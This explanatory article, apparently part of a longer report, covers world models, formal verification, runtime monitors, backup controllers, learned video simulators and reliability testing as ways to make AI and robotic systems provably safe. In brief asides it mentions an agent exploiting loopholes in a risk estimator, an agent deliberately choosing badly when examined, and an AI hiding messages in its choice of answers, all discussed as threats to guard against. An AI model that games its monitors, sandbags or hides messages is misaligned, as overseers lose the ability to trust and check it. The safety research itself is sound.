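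Both rules require the true theory to be on the list. If nobody thought of oil, the second rule gives a risk of at most 1% at any setting of α. More data may not reveal that the true theory is missing. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a fair coin and a learner that considers only two theories, one that the coin is biased towards heads and the other that it is equally biased towards tails. If the biases are 70%, a run of tosses with ten more heads than tails favours the first theory by about 4,800 to 1, and such a surplus is common in 100 fair tosses. The learner keeps switching between being almost certain of one wrong theory and almost certain of the other.

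When the observations are independent, a theory close to the truth can partly substitute for the true one. Bengio and colleagues note that the posterior then concentrates on the theories on the list that best match the true pattern of observations. But a theory can predict observations well and still be badly wrong about danger. If the cart slips on oil in one stop in 10,000, a theory that puts the chance at one in a million predicts nearly every stop as well as the true theory does, yet it understates the danger a hundredfold.

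They tested the rules on a simulated agent that chose among ten options up to 25 times. The rewards depended on a hidden pattern, one of 1,024 possibilities. An unusually high reward caused an explosion that ended the game, so seeking reward conflicted with safety. When α was small, the second rule rejected almost every action, and the agent earned little but seldom caused an explosion. When α was close to 1, the rule rarely rejected an action, and explosions were common. With values in between, it did about as well as averaging over the theories, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

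This was a favourable test, because the true pattern was always on the list and had a known prior of 1/1,024. Even so, 95% confidence would require α below about 0.00005. A rule that used the true risk of every action also allowed frequent explosions when its limit was 10% per action. Taking a 10% risk 25 times gives a 93% chance of at least one explosion.

Bengio and colleagues list several unsolved problems. Computing the posteriors for realistic theories is very hard, so a neural network would probably have to estimate them. The agent might then learn to find loopholes in the network's estimates, which would be model exploitation directed at the risk estimator. Another problem is finding methods that work with partial explanations, so that no single theory has to describe everything correctly.

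### Checking the model during operation

A team can also check for signs that its model is failing while the system runs. ModelPlex, a method that Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer introduced in 2014, derives these checks from the model itself. A theorem prover turns the verified model into a formula about successive measurements and proves that the model allows any run that keeps satisfying the formula. The model's safety proof therefore applies to any such run. An engineer who wrote the checks by hand, without proving that they match the model, might check the wrong thing.

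For the cart, one such check would be whether the speed falls by at least 0.08 m/s every tenth of a second once the brakes have had 0.3 s to grip. ModelPlex also produces a check that compares each of the controller's commands with those the proof permits. The controller can then be an unverified neural network, as long as a safe command replaces any that fails the check.

Suppose the cart enters the oily aisle at 1.3 m/s and starts braking 1.5 m from a person. The brakes take 0.3 s to grip, the longest delay the model allows, so nothing seems wrong yet. A tenth of a second later, the speed has fallen by 0.05 m/s instead of 0.08, and the monitor detects the error. The cart is now just under a metre from the person and needs almost 1.6 m to stop. The alarm comes about a second before the collision, but the brakes are already fully on.

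A monitor has to observe the relevant variable while there is still time to act. Low friction has almost no effect on a cart rolling at a steady speed, so the measurements look normal until it brakes. The team could have the cart brake briefly every few metres when nobody is near, or fit a sensor that detects liquid on the floor. Brief braking would miss a small patch of oil between two tests. Measurement errors cause further delay, because a noisy speed sensor might need several readings to distinguish 0.05 from 0.08 m/s.

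### A simple controller in reserve

The *simplex* design, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, deals with late alarms by switching controllers early. A complicated controller normally runs the system, and a simple, verified one takes over while it can still bring the system to safety.

The cart's backup controller could only brake fully. It can prevent a collision as long as the nearest person is at least 0.3v + v²/1.6 away. If the switch checks this ten times a second, a cart at 2 m/s travels 0.2 m between checks, so the backup has to take over at 3.3 m instead of 3.1 m. This works even if the complicated controller is broken, so nobody needs to prove anything about it.

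The formula for the cart is a simple example of a *certificate*, a mathematical object that shows that a property holds. People can't write such formulas by hand for a power grid with a neural controller. ARIA hopes AI systems will find them, because checking a certificate takes far less work than finding one.

The design also shortens the period that the verifier has to cover. Ammann describes a version in which the verifier predicts only a couple of steps ahead and checks that the backup could still recover the system from there. If it couldn't, the backup takes over at once. Repeating this check protects the cart for a whole shift without predicting the whole shift, and each check starts from new measurements, so prediction errors don't accumulate. The model still has to predict correctly how the cart will behave under the backup until it has stopped.

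Where there is no such backup, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving an AI system for a limited time, after which it shuts down or enters a safe mode unless the verifier has approved it again. A shorter period is easier to verify but leaves less time to complete the next verification.

These methods all assume that a safe mode exists. A cart can stop, but shutting down a power grid may harm the people who depend on it. The backup must also work in the conditions that made the model wrong. On the oily floor, the cart's backup controller is useless because it relies on the same brakes and friction. A soft bumper would be a better last defence because it doesn't depend on friction.

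### Whether useful limits exist

Critics of guaranteed safety doubt that limits for a complex domain can be both sound and tight enough to be useful. Ammann can answer their complaint about monitors, because her guarantee holds only under a condition, and monitoring is an extra defence for when that condition fails.

She finds it harder to answer the doubt about useful limits. Another sceptic asked her how anyone could overapproximate human psychology. The question matters because she wants the approach to handle AI systems that can manipulate the people who talk to them. A model that allows every possible reaction to a persuasive message allows almost anything, so the only provably safe policy might be to send no messages.

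Ammann partly answers this by restricting the approach. She excludes chatbots and chaotic systems, and considers the approach less suitable where the outcome depends on what particular people do, unless their differences average out. For example, if each of a million households independently has a 1% chance of running a kettle, the number of kettles in use will almost certainly be between 9,500 and 10,500. A grid operator can work with that range, but nobody can make a comparably certain prediction about one household. The range fails when people stop acting independently, such as when many of them turn on their kettles at the end of a popular television broadcast.

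She also proposes limiting what the AI system can communicate. Suppose a task has exactly one correct solution, and the system must prove that its answer is correct and unique. The system can then only give that answer or decline, so it conveys at most one bit and has little opportunity to hide a message. If 1,024 answers are equally acceptable, its choice among them can carry ten bits, and a thousand such choices could carry a message of about 200 words. This approach replaces a model of human psychology with assumptions that are much easier to examine: the correct answer is harmless, and the system has no other channel, such as how long it takes to reply.

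ARIA expects that verification may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness in models of epidemics, ecosystems or the economy, where the causes are uncertain. Checking for consistency could expose contradictions in a model of an epidemic, but only validation could show whether the disease spreads the way the model describes.

### Whether the assumptions ever end

Each of these defences depends on a further assumption, and a critic can ask for evidence of that one too. But some of the new assumptions are certain to be improvements on the ones they replace. "The cart brakes at 0.8 m/s² or more" is true whenever "the cart brakes at 2 m/s²" is true, and in many other cases, so it can't be less probable.

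Adding a monitor or a backup is different, because it requires a new assumption, such as "the speed sensor works", that doesn't follow from the team's earlier ones. It helps because harm now requires two failures. That is how the earlier arithmetic got from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁵, with only one inadequate model in a hundred leading to harm. However, that one-in-a-hundred figure has to hold on the shifts when the limit fails, and the team will have done most of its tests on ordinary shifts. A leak of hydraulic fluid could make the floor slippery, weaken the brakes and cover the sensor all at once.

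So the regress weakens when the next defence can work even if the last one has failed, but it never ends in a proof. In practice, people stop at an assumption they can test often or enforce. For the cart, this might be that a padded bumper injures nobody at 0.3 m/s, which a laboratory could test hundreds of times on dummies. It is hard to think of an equally small assumption that would make an AI system safe if it could trade, write software and persuade people.

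The advocates don't claim that the regress ends. ARIA writes that as verification scales up, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", and that people have to audit these carefully. ARIA thus accepts much of the relocation argument, but sees the move as an advantage because there is less to audit. It is also funding tools that show reviewers edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. Such tools could have shown the warehouse team a delayed brake or an oily floor, if the tools' developers had included that case or the AI systems inside the tools had generated it.

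### What the Safeguarded AI programme has built

ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme originally planned to test this approach on physical systems. According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), nine British teams were developing methods for quantitative safety guarantees. ARIA reports that one first-round team, which works on pharmaceutical supply chains, interviewed more than 80 professionals, built a library of mathematical models and is now working with industrial partners to build and test products.

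ARIA then cancelled the machine-learning part of the programme in late 2025 and moved its £18 million into tools for modelling and verification. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, said the programme would more likely than not have selected none of the applicants. He also wanted results sooner, and pointed out that feedback is much faster in information technology. Frequent feedback makes models easier to validate, so the change also moved the programme towards an easier kind of problem.

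ARIA later dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems, although the first-round projects will run to completion. It explained that the programme had assumed developers might not make the riskiest AI systems openly available, and that events had proved this wrong. In its revised plan of May 2026, ARIA gave the further reason that it had come to think countries were less likely to agree in time to put powerful AI behind verifying gatekeepers.

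By late 2026 the programme was concentrating on cybersecurity. ARIA was funding eight projects with £22 million, on problems ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. It was also inviting more teams to apply for awards of £2.5 million to £3.5 million each, according to *ARIA*, Innovate UK Business Connect's notice of the call. The teams must use AI to produce machine-checked proofs of important security properties, "under clearly stated threat models and assumptions", as ARIA puts it. A separate team then attacks each system. The attackers may look outside the stated assumptions, so the attacks test the model as well as the proof.

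The cybersecurity work has a good precedent. In HACMS, a programme run by the American defence research agency DARPA, software that included the formally verified seL4 microkernel withstood sustained attacks on real systems, among them a crewed helicopter. The new projects should show whether AI can reduce the work of producing such proofs enough to make them practical for widely used software.

They will show much less about whether anyone can write sound and useful limits for a hospital, a supply chain or a city. In early 2025 one critic asked for a demonstration instead of more papers, and supporters replied that ARIA's projects would serve as tests. For physical systems, a demonstration now depends mainly on the first-round projects and any extensions they receive before the programme ends in late 2027.

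## World models that are themselves learned

Nobody can write equations for everything that happens when a robot folds a towel or pushes grapes into a lunch box, so robot makers increasingly train neural networks to predict it. Some generate video. Given a camera image and planned movements, they predict what the robot's cameras would record. Others predict changes in a *latent state*, a compressed summary of the scene that omits most of the visual detail. Engineers use these models to train and test policies. The driving company Wayve, for example, built GAIA-3 partly to evaluate the safety of self-driving cars.

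If engineers can run a network like this without the policy, it is an explicit world model at level 1 on the scale from 0 to 5, but nobody can read its assumptions. Anyone who reads the warehouse cart's braking equation can see that it has no term for a delay. To find the same omission in a network with billions of weights, an engineer has to give the model a brake command and watch how soon the predicted cart slows down, which she will do only if she has thought of delays. A network trained on recordings of real stops may reproduce the delay even if nobody thought of it, but any omissions that remain are harder to find than they would be in an equation.

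### Testing robots in generated video

Engineers test a policy inside a video model by showing the policy a generated image instead of a real one. The policy chooses an action, the video model generates the next images, and this repeats until the task ends. A person or another AI model then watches the video and judges whether the robot succeeded. This saves a lot of work. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation of 2,500 real trials that took 100 hours of human labour.

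They also studied which models work well for testing. They chained 324,000 generated segments into full episodes of 20 to 30 segments each, and people scored how well each episode matched a real robot's run. Models with more consistent backgrounds from frame to frame tended to score worse, with a correlation of −0.45 (−1 would mean that one quantity falls along a straight line as the other rises). A model can score very well on background consistency by producing a still picture that ignores the robot's actions. Several general-purpose video models began plausibly, but over 40 seconds the camera drifted and objects changed into other things.

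*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) adapts the video generator Veo 2 to a two-armed robot. The researchers checked the model's predictions against more than 1,600 real trials of eight versions of a policy. In familiar surroundings, the model ranked the eight versions accurately but predicted less success than the real robots achieved. The researchers also edited the starting images to change the background, add small or large soft toys, or swap in an unfamiliar object for the robot to handle, then built the same scenes in the laboratory. The model correctly predicted that, of these changes, the unfamiliar object would hurt the strongest policy's performance most.

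Others have found errors in the opposite direction. The model in *ProWorld* (2026) overrates weak policies, and both models in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) made tasks look easier than they were. One cause, according to *DreamTrue* (2026), is that models often show a robot completing a grasp that failed in reality. Recordings of failures can reduce this bias, as they did for *ProWorld*.

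The highest correlation comes from *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), but its test was easier in that no policy had to respond to generated images. The model received the sequence of actions each policy had chosen. If those actions came from real runs, they may also have revealed the result, since a robot that drops a cup often reaches for it again. In *Physical Canvas* (2026), the agreement depended heavily on whether the model's training included extra information about the physical state.

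| Study | Comparison | Correlation of success rates | Bias or limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choromanski and colleagues | 8 policies, 5 tasks | 0.86 for one policy across four kinds of change | Predicts too little success; runs last 8 seconds |
| *ProWorld* | 12 pairs of policy and task | 0.95; two other models reached 0.33 and 0.67 | Overrates weak policies |
| *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* | 6 policies, 90 sessions each | 0.983 | Policies did not respond to the generated video |
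| *Physical Canvas* | 3 policies, 4 tasks, 60 scenes for each pair | 0.89 on average; 0.60 without the extra information | Improvement varied widely between tasks |
| *Persistent Robot World Models* | 3 tasks, 5 real runs per task and policy | Higher than an earlier model's | Makes tasks look easier |
| *DreamTrue* | 4 policies, 3 tasks, 2 levels of difficulty | 0.94, comparing ranks | The comparison was with a conventional simulator, not a real robot |

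### Why a good ranking is not a failure rate

A team deciding which of two policies to develop further needs only a ranking, but a safety case requires the failure rate itself. A high correlation between predicted and real failure rates is little evidence that the predicted rates are accurate. Suppose three policies really fail 1%, 10% and 20% of the time, and a model predicts 0.1%, 1% and 2%. The ranking is perfect and the correlation is exactly 1, but the model understates every failure rate tenfold.

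The line that best fits the results in *ProWorld* is

predicted success = 0.82 × real success + 10.53,

with both rates in per cent. On this line, a policy that always fails appears to succeed 10.5% of the time, and a policy that never fails appears to fail 7.5% of the time. A team could use the line to correct the model's predictions, but individual results scatter around it. If the real success rates had a standard deviation of 25 points, a correlation of 0.95 would leave a typical error of 25 × √(1 − 0.95²), or about 8 points, after the best straight-line correction. That is accurate enough to compare policies that succeed 30% and 70% of the time, but not to tell a failure rate of 1% from one of 0.01%. The model in *DreamTrue* was right to within half a point on average over 24 conditions, yet its average error within each condition was 7 points.

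More simulated trials don't solve this. A million generated runs would measure the failure rate inside the model very precisely, but only real trials can show how far that rate is from the robot's actual failure rate. If a robot completes 90 real sessions without a failure, the formula for repeated tests gives 95% confidence only that its failure rate is below 3.3%. The comparison of six policies used 90 sessions for each, so it could not have validated the model for failures much rarer than that.

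Simulated and real trials can still be worth combining. Suppose a team runs 100 real trials and simulates each one from the same starting position, and the model gets the outcome wrong in 10 of them. The team can use the average difference between the real and simulated outcomes to correct the results of a large simulated sample.

| Real failure rate | Standard error from the real trials alone | Standard error after combining |
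|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 points | about 3 points |
| 1% | 1 point | about 3 points |

The simulation makes the estimate worse for the reliable policy. This simple method helps with rare failures only if the model is wrong less often than the policy fails. Giving the simulation less weight would limit the error it adds but also remove most of its benefit.

Learned models seem more useful for finding dangers. Choromanski and colleagues added hazards to images and tested their strongest policy on them. Told to grab a red block quickly, the simulated robot moved its gripper into contact with a person's hand. Told to close a laptop, it closed the lid without first removing a pair of scissors. The researchers then reproduced both mistakes on a real robot, using props. Once a real trial confirms a failure, the model's accuracy no longer matters. But if a search finds nothing, the model may still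 be missing a real danger.

### The learned environment as an object of oversight

The accuracy of these models matters most when people rely on them to approve a system. In *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era*, a July policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2026) argue that AI oversight has so far focused mainly on what a system generates and which actions it may take. World models add a third concern, the validity of the learned environment. Rules about content and permissions won't reveal that a convincing simulation has its physics wrong, and every system trained or certified in that simulation "inherits the flaw silently, at scale".

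Their example is a model that understates the risk of skidding in rain. A vehicle trained in that model may learn to drive too fast, and it will still score well if it is tested in the same model. The cart could fail in the same way. Suppose a network trained on dry floors predicts that a cart moving at 2 m/s always stops in 1.0 m. A policy trained in this model learns to brake 1.1 m from a person and passes every simulated test, even when the picture shows a wet floor. On a real wet floor the cart needs 2.0 m to stop, so it hits the person at about 1.3 m/s.

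Sharing a model can also help, because hundreds of robot makers together may be able to afford validation that is too expensive for one. But correcting the model doesn't correct the policies already trained in it, so their makers need to know which version each policy used. Stanford Law School's *World Models and the Validity of the Learned Environment* lists simulator versions among the records a deployer should keep. It also says the deployer must establish that the environment is valid for the intended use before anyone trusts the system.

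Zhang and colleagues conclude that no existing benchmark gives policymakers an adequate basis for judging a world model in safety-critical use. Early video benchmarks measure visual quality and smoothness. Newer ones test physical common sense or usefulness to robots, but a model can score well on them despite weak physical reasoning. The benchmark in the *GigaWorld-1* study compares outcomes with those of real robots, but it covers only eight handling tasks and can't support claims about rare accidents. Until better methods exist, Zhang and colleagues want existing safety rules to keep requiring rigorous field tests. They also want independent evaluators to set the test conditions. Otherwise, a city buying a self-driving shuttle might have to rely on the manufacturer's simulator, and couldn't tell whether the vehicle is robust or does well only in the conditions the manufacturer chose. Fei-Fei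 Li, who co-wrote the brief, runs a company that develops world models, though these conclusions are unlikely to help sell them.

Zou explains why more accurate prediction would not be enough by itself for assurance, which means justified confidence that a system will remain acceptably safe, including when conditions change. A model may learn that collisions are more common in poor visibility, but assurance often requires knowing how much a drop in visibility reduces a particular vehicle's safety, which is a causal question.

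Recorded data can even suggest the wrong answer to such a question. Suppose human drivers always slowed the carts to 1 m/s on wet floors, where they stopped in 0.5 m, and drove at 2 m/s on dry floors, where they stopped in 1.0 m. A network could predict every recorded stop correctly and still have learned that carts stop sooner on wet floors. If a policy drove a cart at 2 m/s on a wet floor, it would need 2.0 m to stop, but the records contain no such stop that could correct the network's error.

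Zou proposes "structural causal world models" to support this kind of reasoning. With a causal model, an engineer could see whether speed and floor surface each separately affect stopping distance. She would still need measurements of fast stops on wet floors, or a reliable theory of friction, to predict the distances accurately.

### What a capable agent must have learned

A developer might try to avoid these problems by building no world model at all, since many policies go straight from observations to actions. But Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that a sufficiently capable agent of this kind must have learned a predictive model anyway, and that someone could recover it from the agent's choices. They make these assumptions:

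- The environment has finitely many states, and the agent can observe the current state completely.
- The agent has at least two actions. The probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action, and never changes.
- Every state is reachable from every other state.
- The agent always makes the same choice in the same circumstances, given the same goal.
- The agent can pursue any goal made of up to n sub-goals in sequence, or a choice between such sequences. For each goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best that any agent could achieve.

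The last condition is a limit on *regret*, which is how far the agent falls short of the best possible performance. Let P be the real probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. The probability recovered from the agent's choices then differs from P by at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

In the proof, an examiner gives the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and observes which one it pursues. Suppose the cart slips 30% of the time on a certain ramp. The examiner asks it to climb the ramp 100 times and either slip at most k times or slip more than k times. Its first move has to show which goal it has chosen. A competent cart chooses the first goal when k is 40 and the second when k is 20. By varying k, the examiner finds that the cart switches at about 30, which reveals that its probability of slipping is about 30%.

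The next table gives the limit on the error, in percentage points, for an agent with δ = 0.1.

| Sub-goals in sequence (n) | Event with a 30% chance | Event with a 0.1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 22 | 1.5 |
| 101 | 6.8 | 0.47 |
| 10,001 | 0.68 | 0.047 |

The recovered model becomes more accurate as the agent masters longer goals or makes fewer mistakes. Competence at long goals matters more, since raising δ from 0.1 to 0.5 increases the limit on the error by only about a third. Even with 101 sub-goals, the limit for the rare event is nearly five times the event's own probability. Under the theorem, the agent's choices could therefore be consistent both with brakes that fail once in a thousand stops and with brakes that never fail. Determining that probability to within a tenth of its value would take a sequence of more than 200,000 sub-goals. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that agents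 need not learn rare transitions, which is a serious limitation for safety because most accidents are rare.

They also prove that an agent that optimizes only for immediate outcomes need not have learned any of these probabilities. It has to identify the action most likely to work, but not estimate how likely that is. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, they recovered fairly accurate models even from agents that violated the assumption about regret by failing completely at some goals. The average error still fell as the agents learned to reach longer goals.

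Richens and colleagues suggest that people could extract models from capable agents and use them to make those agents safer. This would help where an agent understands an environment better than its supervisors do. However, the extracted model is accurate only if the agent is competent across the required goals, which people would have to establish by testing the agent. An agent that deliberately chose badly when questioned would produce a false model. The procedure also has to recover a probability for every combination of state, action and next state. The experiment had 2,000 of these combinations, but a robot with cameras would have far too many to list. The theorem doesn't cover environments the agent can only partly observe.

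The theorem does support the advocates of explicit models on one point, since a developer who chooses not to build a world model may still end up depending on one that nobody has examined.

### Good predictions from an incoherent map

Success at a single task is much weaker evidence that a network has learned a sound model. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks on turn-by-turn directions between places in Manhattan, using taxi-ride data. One network, trained on shortest routes, found the shortest route for 97% of new pairs of start and destination, and almost every turn it predicted was legal. The researchers could also work out the taxi's current intersection from the network's internal state in 91% of cases.

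They then reconstructed the street maps that the networks' routes implied. The maps contained streets that ran in impossible directions or passed over other streets on flyovers. To check whether occasional errors could explain this, they added errors at the same rate to routes from the true map. The map reconstructed from those routes looked much more like Manhattan.

The networks also performed badly on detours. When the researchers gave each turn a 1% chance of being replaced with another legal turn, the share of valid routes from the network trained on shortest routes fell from 99% to 69%. At a 10% chance, it fell to 8%. A network trained on random routes did much better, producing valid routes 97% of the time even when the researchers replaced half its turns.

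Counting legal moves can miss such faults. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000. A program that chooses a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, although it has no information about the board. A more demanding test checks whether a network allows the same continuations after two different routes to the same intersection. The network trained on shortest routes scored 0.10 out of 1, and the one trained on random routes scored 0.50.

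The same tests complicate the evidence from Othello-GPT. A version trained on computer-generated games did well on them, but one trained on championship games failed to recognise most cases where different openings led to the same board. The two had scored about equally on earlier tests.

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar study on planets. The researchers trained a network on 10 million simulated solar systems until it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. They then trained it further to predict the force of gravity on each planet, and searched for a formula that described its answers. Newton's law says the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The researchers found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. Three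 did not include the distance. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities gave Newton's law every time.

These were fairly small, specialised networks, and the planet study tested how a network adapts to a new task, a test that may not reveal everything the network has encoded. Even so, the results show that a model can predict familiar data almost perfectly and still fail on a closely related question.

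The taxi network's results don't contradict the theorem by Richens and colleagues, which applies to agents that are competent at long sequences of varied goals. The network was good at one kind of goal, along routes like those in its training data. A network with a badly incoherent map would probably fail at some of the more varied goals, as this one did with detours. Testers can therefore learn much more about a hidden model from varied and unusual tasks than from a high score on typical ones.

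### World models written as programs

A program that stores Manhattan as a list of intersections and streets can't have the taxi network's fault, because it looks up the same entry for an intersection whichever way the taxi got there. If a language model writes the program, as Dalrymple and colleagues suggest, people can still read it, run it one line at a time and check it with a verifier. The program could still be out of date if the city closed a street yesterday.

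Suppose a language model receives records of the cart with the delayed brakes, all at 2 m/s, and writes two programs that fit them. One includes the delay, and the other omits it and assumes weaker brakes instead. A reviewer can see how the programs differ and work out that measuring one stop from 1 m/s to within a few centimetres would decide between them. Two neural networks might disagree just as much, but nobody could read the reason, or correct one assumption and be sure the rest had stayed the same.

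Neither program accounts for wet floors, and the slow stop would not reveal the omission. A language model may also rewrite a program hundreds of times until it matches the records. The match is then weak evidence that the program is correct, just as it was for the readjusted groundwater models. Another reason for caution is that language models have a mixed record at writing specifications for software, which is much better documented than warehouses are.

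Readability also has limits. One engineer can check 200 lines describing a cart's brakes in an afternoon, but nobody could check 200,000 lines describing a warehouse and its staff with the same care. The program may also rely on a neural network for its inputs. For example, a camera and an image classifier may have to supply the value of a variable for whether the floor is wet, and reading the program won't show how often they are wrong.

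A team could use both kinds of model by searching a learned video model for unexpected failures, checking them on a real cart, and then looking for the variable missing from the program. If the video shows the cart sliding into a shelf and a real trial confirms it, the engineer can see that the program has no variable for the floor and add one before running the proof again.

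## Whether a model is easier to validate than learned behaviour

A team can also test the finished system without a world model, by running it many times and counting the failures. This requires no theory of how floors or people behave, and it catches faults that nobody thought of, such as the warehouse cart's delayed brakes. Whether a model is worth validating depends first on how much such testing can show about the system's reliability.

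### How many tests a low failure rate needs

The formula used earlier for weather forecasts has a simple approximation called the *rule of three*. If a system completes n independent trials without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/n. This is because a system that fails with probability p in each trial gets through n trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is small, this is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ, which falls to 5% when np is about 3. Three thousand stops without a failure therefore support the claim that the cart fails less than about once in a thousand stops.

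Critical systems in airliners are usually required to have less than one catastrophic failure in 10⁹ hours. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets this requirement would take 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years, of operation without a failure. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, note that the requirement isn't extravagant, since at this rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft still has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

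Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, similarly calculated at NASA how long engineers would have to wait, on average, to see one failure in a system with a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing during a ten-hour flight.

| Copies running at the same time | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
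| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

They added that such systems are so expensive that engineers can rarely test more than ten copies.

Developers also repair faults as they find them, and Butler and Finelli tried to extrapolate from the resulting improvement, using data from six experimental programs. One program failed on 98% of inputs after its first repair and on fewer than 0.1% after its sixth. If the trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to reach the aircraft standard, and finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years. Developers find the faults that cause frequent errors first. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and ruling that out by testing requires another long run of the program.

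Littlewood and Strigini also give a version for a tester who starts with no opinion about the system. After t₀ hours without a failure, the chance that it will run for another t hours without one is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without failure, the system has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 hours without failure, but only about a 0.1% chance of running another million. A tester who needs more confidence than this must have other grounds for it. A world model could provide them by giving reasons to expect reliability before testing begins.

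Faster computers have made such long tests feasible for some programs. By Butler and Finelli's method, a program that receives one input a day and takes a tenth of a second to test on each input could be tested to the 10⁻⁹ standard in 1.3 years, while a flight controller that receives ten inputs a second would still need more than a million years. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), reviewing their argument about 20 years on in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agreed that it had become practical to simulate very long tests. They thought the main doubts were now whether the simulated test conditions are right and whether the *oracle*, the program or person that decides if each result is correct, can be trusted. Requirements had meanwhile become stricter. Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station needed a protection system that fails at most once in 10⁷ demands, while a later reactor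 design needed one that fails at most once in 10⁹.

Testing can also move the problem to validating a model. A simulated test relies on a model of the conditions of use, so a team that tests its cart in simulation has to validate that model even if it never tries to prove anything.

### What driverless mileage shows

Matching human drivers is a lower standard than the one for aircraft. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the American research organisation RAND, estimates that autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they do no worse than the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The distance is 3 divided by the death rate. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover it. Estimating the death rate to within 20%, rather than only showing that it is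 below a limit, would take about 8.8 billion miles, over which around 96 deaths would be expected at the same rate.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. That is almost the 275 million miles in the RAND calculation, but that distance is enough only if nobody dies. A single death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles.

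Someone also has to decide which deaths count. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports that a man in Dallas died in August 2026 after a car struck him and he then hit a Waymo in the opposite lane. Waymo compares crash rates regardless of who was at fault, so its comparison would presumably include this death. An engineer who wanted to know how often the driving software makes fatal mistakes might well leave it out.

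The mileage supports a much stronger conclusion when serious injuries are counted along with deaths. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes causing either than human drivers would have had over the same distance. The difference is 55 crashes, which implies about 3 instead of about 58. A count of 3 could easily occur by chance if the average were 8, but not if it were 58. The analysis is Waymo's own, though the company publishes the data, and it leaves out motorways. The cities also have hardly any snow, so the result provides little evidence about driving in a Minneapolis winter.

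The count also assumes that the system stays the same. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025) quotes Strigini's defence of the RAND report, which argues that the report's conclusion is right for someone whose only evidence is distance driven without an accident and who assumes that neither the system nor its use changes. Waymo's mileage spans years in which the company has released new software and entered new cities. The company treats the mileage as a retrospective check. Before each release, it relies on a separate *safety case*, an argument, supported by evidence, that the new version's risk is acceptable.

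### Rare events inside a model

A world model also contains claims about rare events, and the rule of three applies to any that rest on counting. If the cart's model includes a brake failure rate below one in a million stops, and trials are the only evidence for it, the team needs 3 million stops without a failure. Putting the figure in a model instead of a test report doesn't reduce the number of trials needed. A learned simulator has the same problem, since it can't learn the frequency of an accident from training data too small to contain one.

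A team can do better only if it has other reasons to believe the model, such as a theory that connects different cases. Suppose the cart can travel at 20 speeds with 10 loads on 5 floors. Without a theory it trusts, a team has to test all 1,000 combinations. If friction sets the cart's deceleration and speed doesn't affect it, the team can measure the deceleration for each of the 50 combinations of load and floor and calculate the rest. This saves 950 tests, but only if deceleration is still independent of speed when the cart is moving fast.

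Engineers can also calculate the rate of a rare failure from the rates of more common ones. A few thousand stops can show that each of the cart's two brakes fails at most once in 1,000 stops, which means at most one double failure in a million if the failures are independent. But Littlewood and Strigini warn that independence is often an unreasonable assumption. Several earlier experiments tested it on programs that separate teams wrote for the same task. Using two programs helped, but much less than it would have if they had failed independently.

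Part of the reason is that some inputs are hard for everyone. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each program fails on a tenth of those and on no others. Each program then fails on 0.1% of all inputs. If the failures were independent across all inputs, both programs would fail together on one input in a million. If they are independent only within the hard inputs, both fail on 1% of those, or one input in 10,000, which is a hundred times as often. The cart's team could measure how often the brakes fail together, but that would again take millions of stops.

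The third way is to test a limit under harsh conditions, as when a team soaks the floor to find the worst braking it needs to allow for. This relies on physical systems changing gradually. A cart that stops in time on a soaked floor will almost certainly stop in time on a damp one. Littlewood and Strigini point out that engineers can't usually reason like this about software, because a slightly different input can lead to a completely different output. A neural network that detects a person in a dim aisle may miss the same person in a slightly brighter one. An engineer can therefore infer more about neighbouring cases from measuring a floor than from testing a network, which makes models of physical surroundings easier to validate in this respect than learned behaviour.

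None of this helps if the model has the wrong structure. Littlewood and Strigini observed in 1993 that engineers often derive a reliability model from the design itself, so the model leaves out whatever the designer overlooked.

### Where a model saves work

A model's biggest practical advantage is that a team can reuse it. Developers constantly update learned policies, and strictly speaking each new version starts with no test record. If a claim about the cart needs 3 million clean stops and the team releases a new policy every month, the team needs 36 million stops a year. The floor and the brakes haven't changed, so a model of them remains valid, and a verifier can check each new policy against it. This advantage disappears if a new policy takes the cart to places where nobody has tested the model, and a planner is rather likely to do that.

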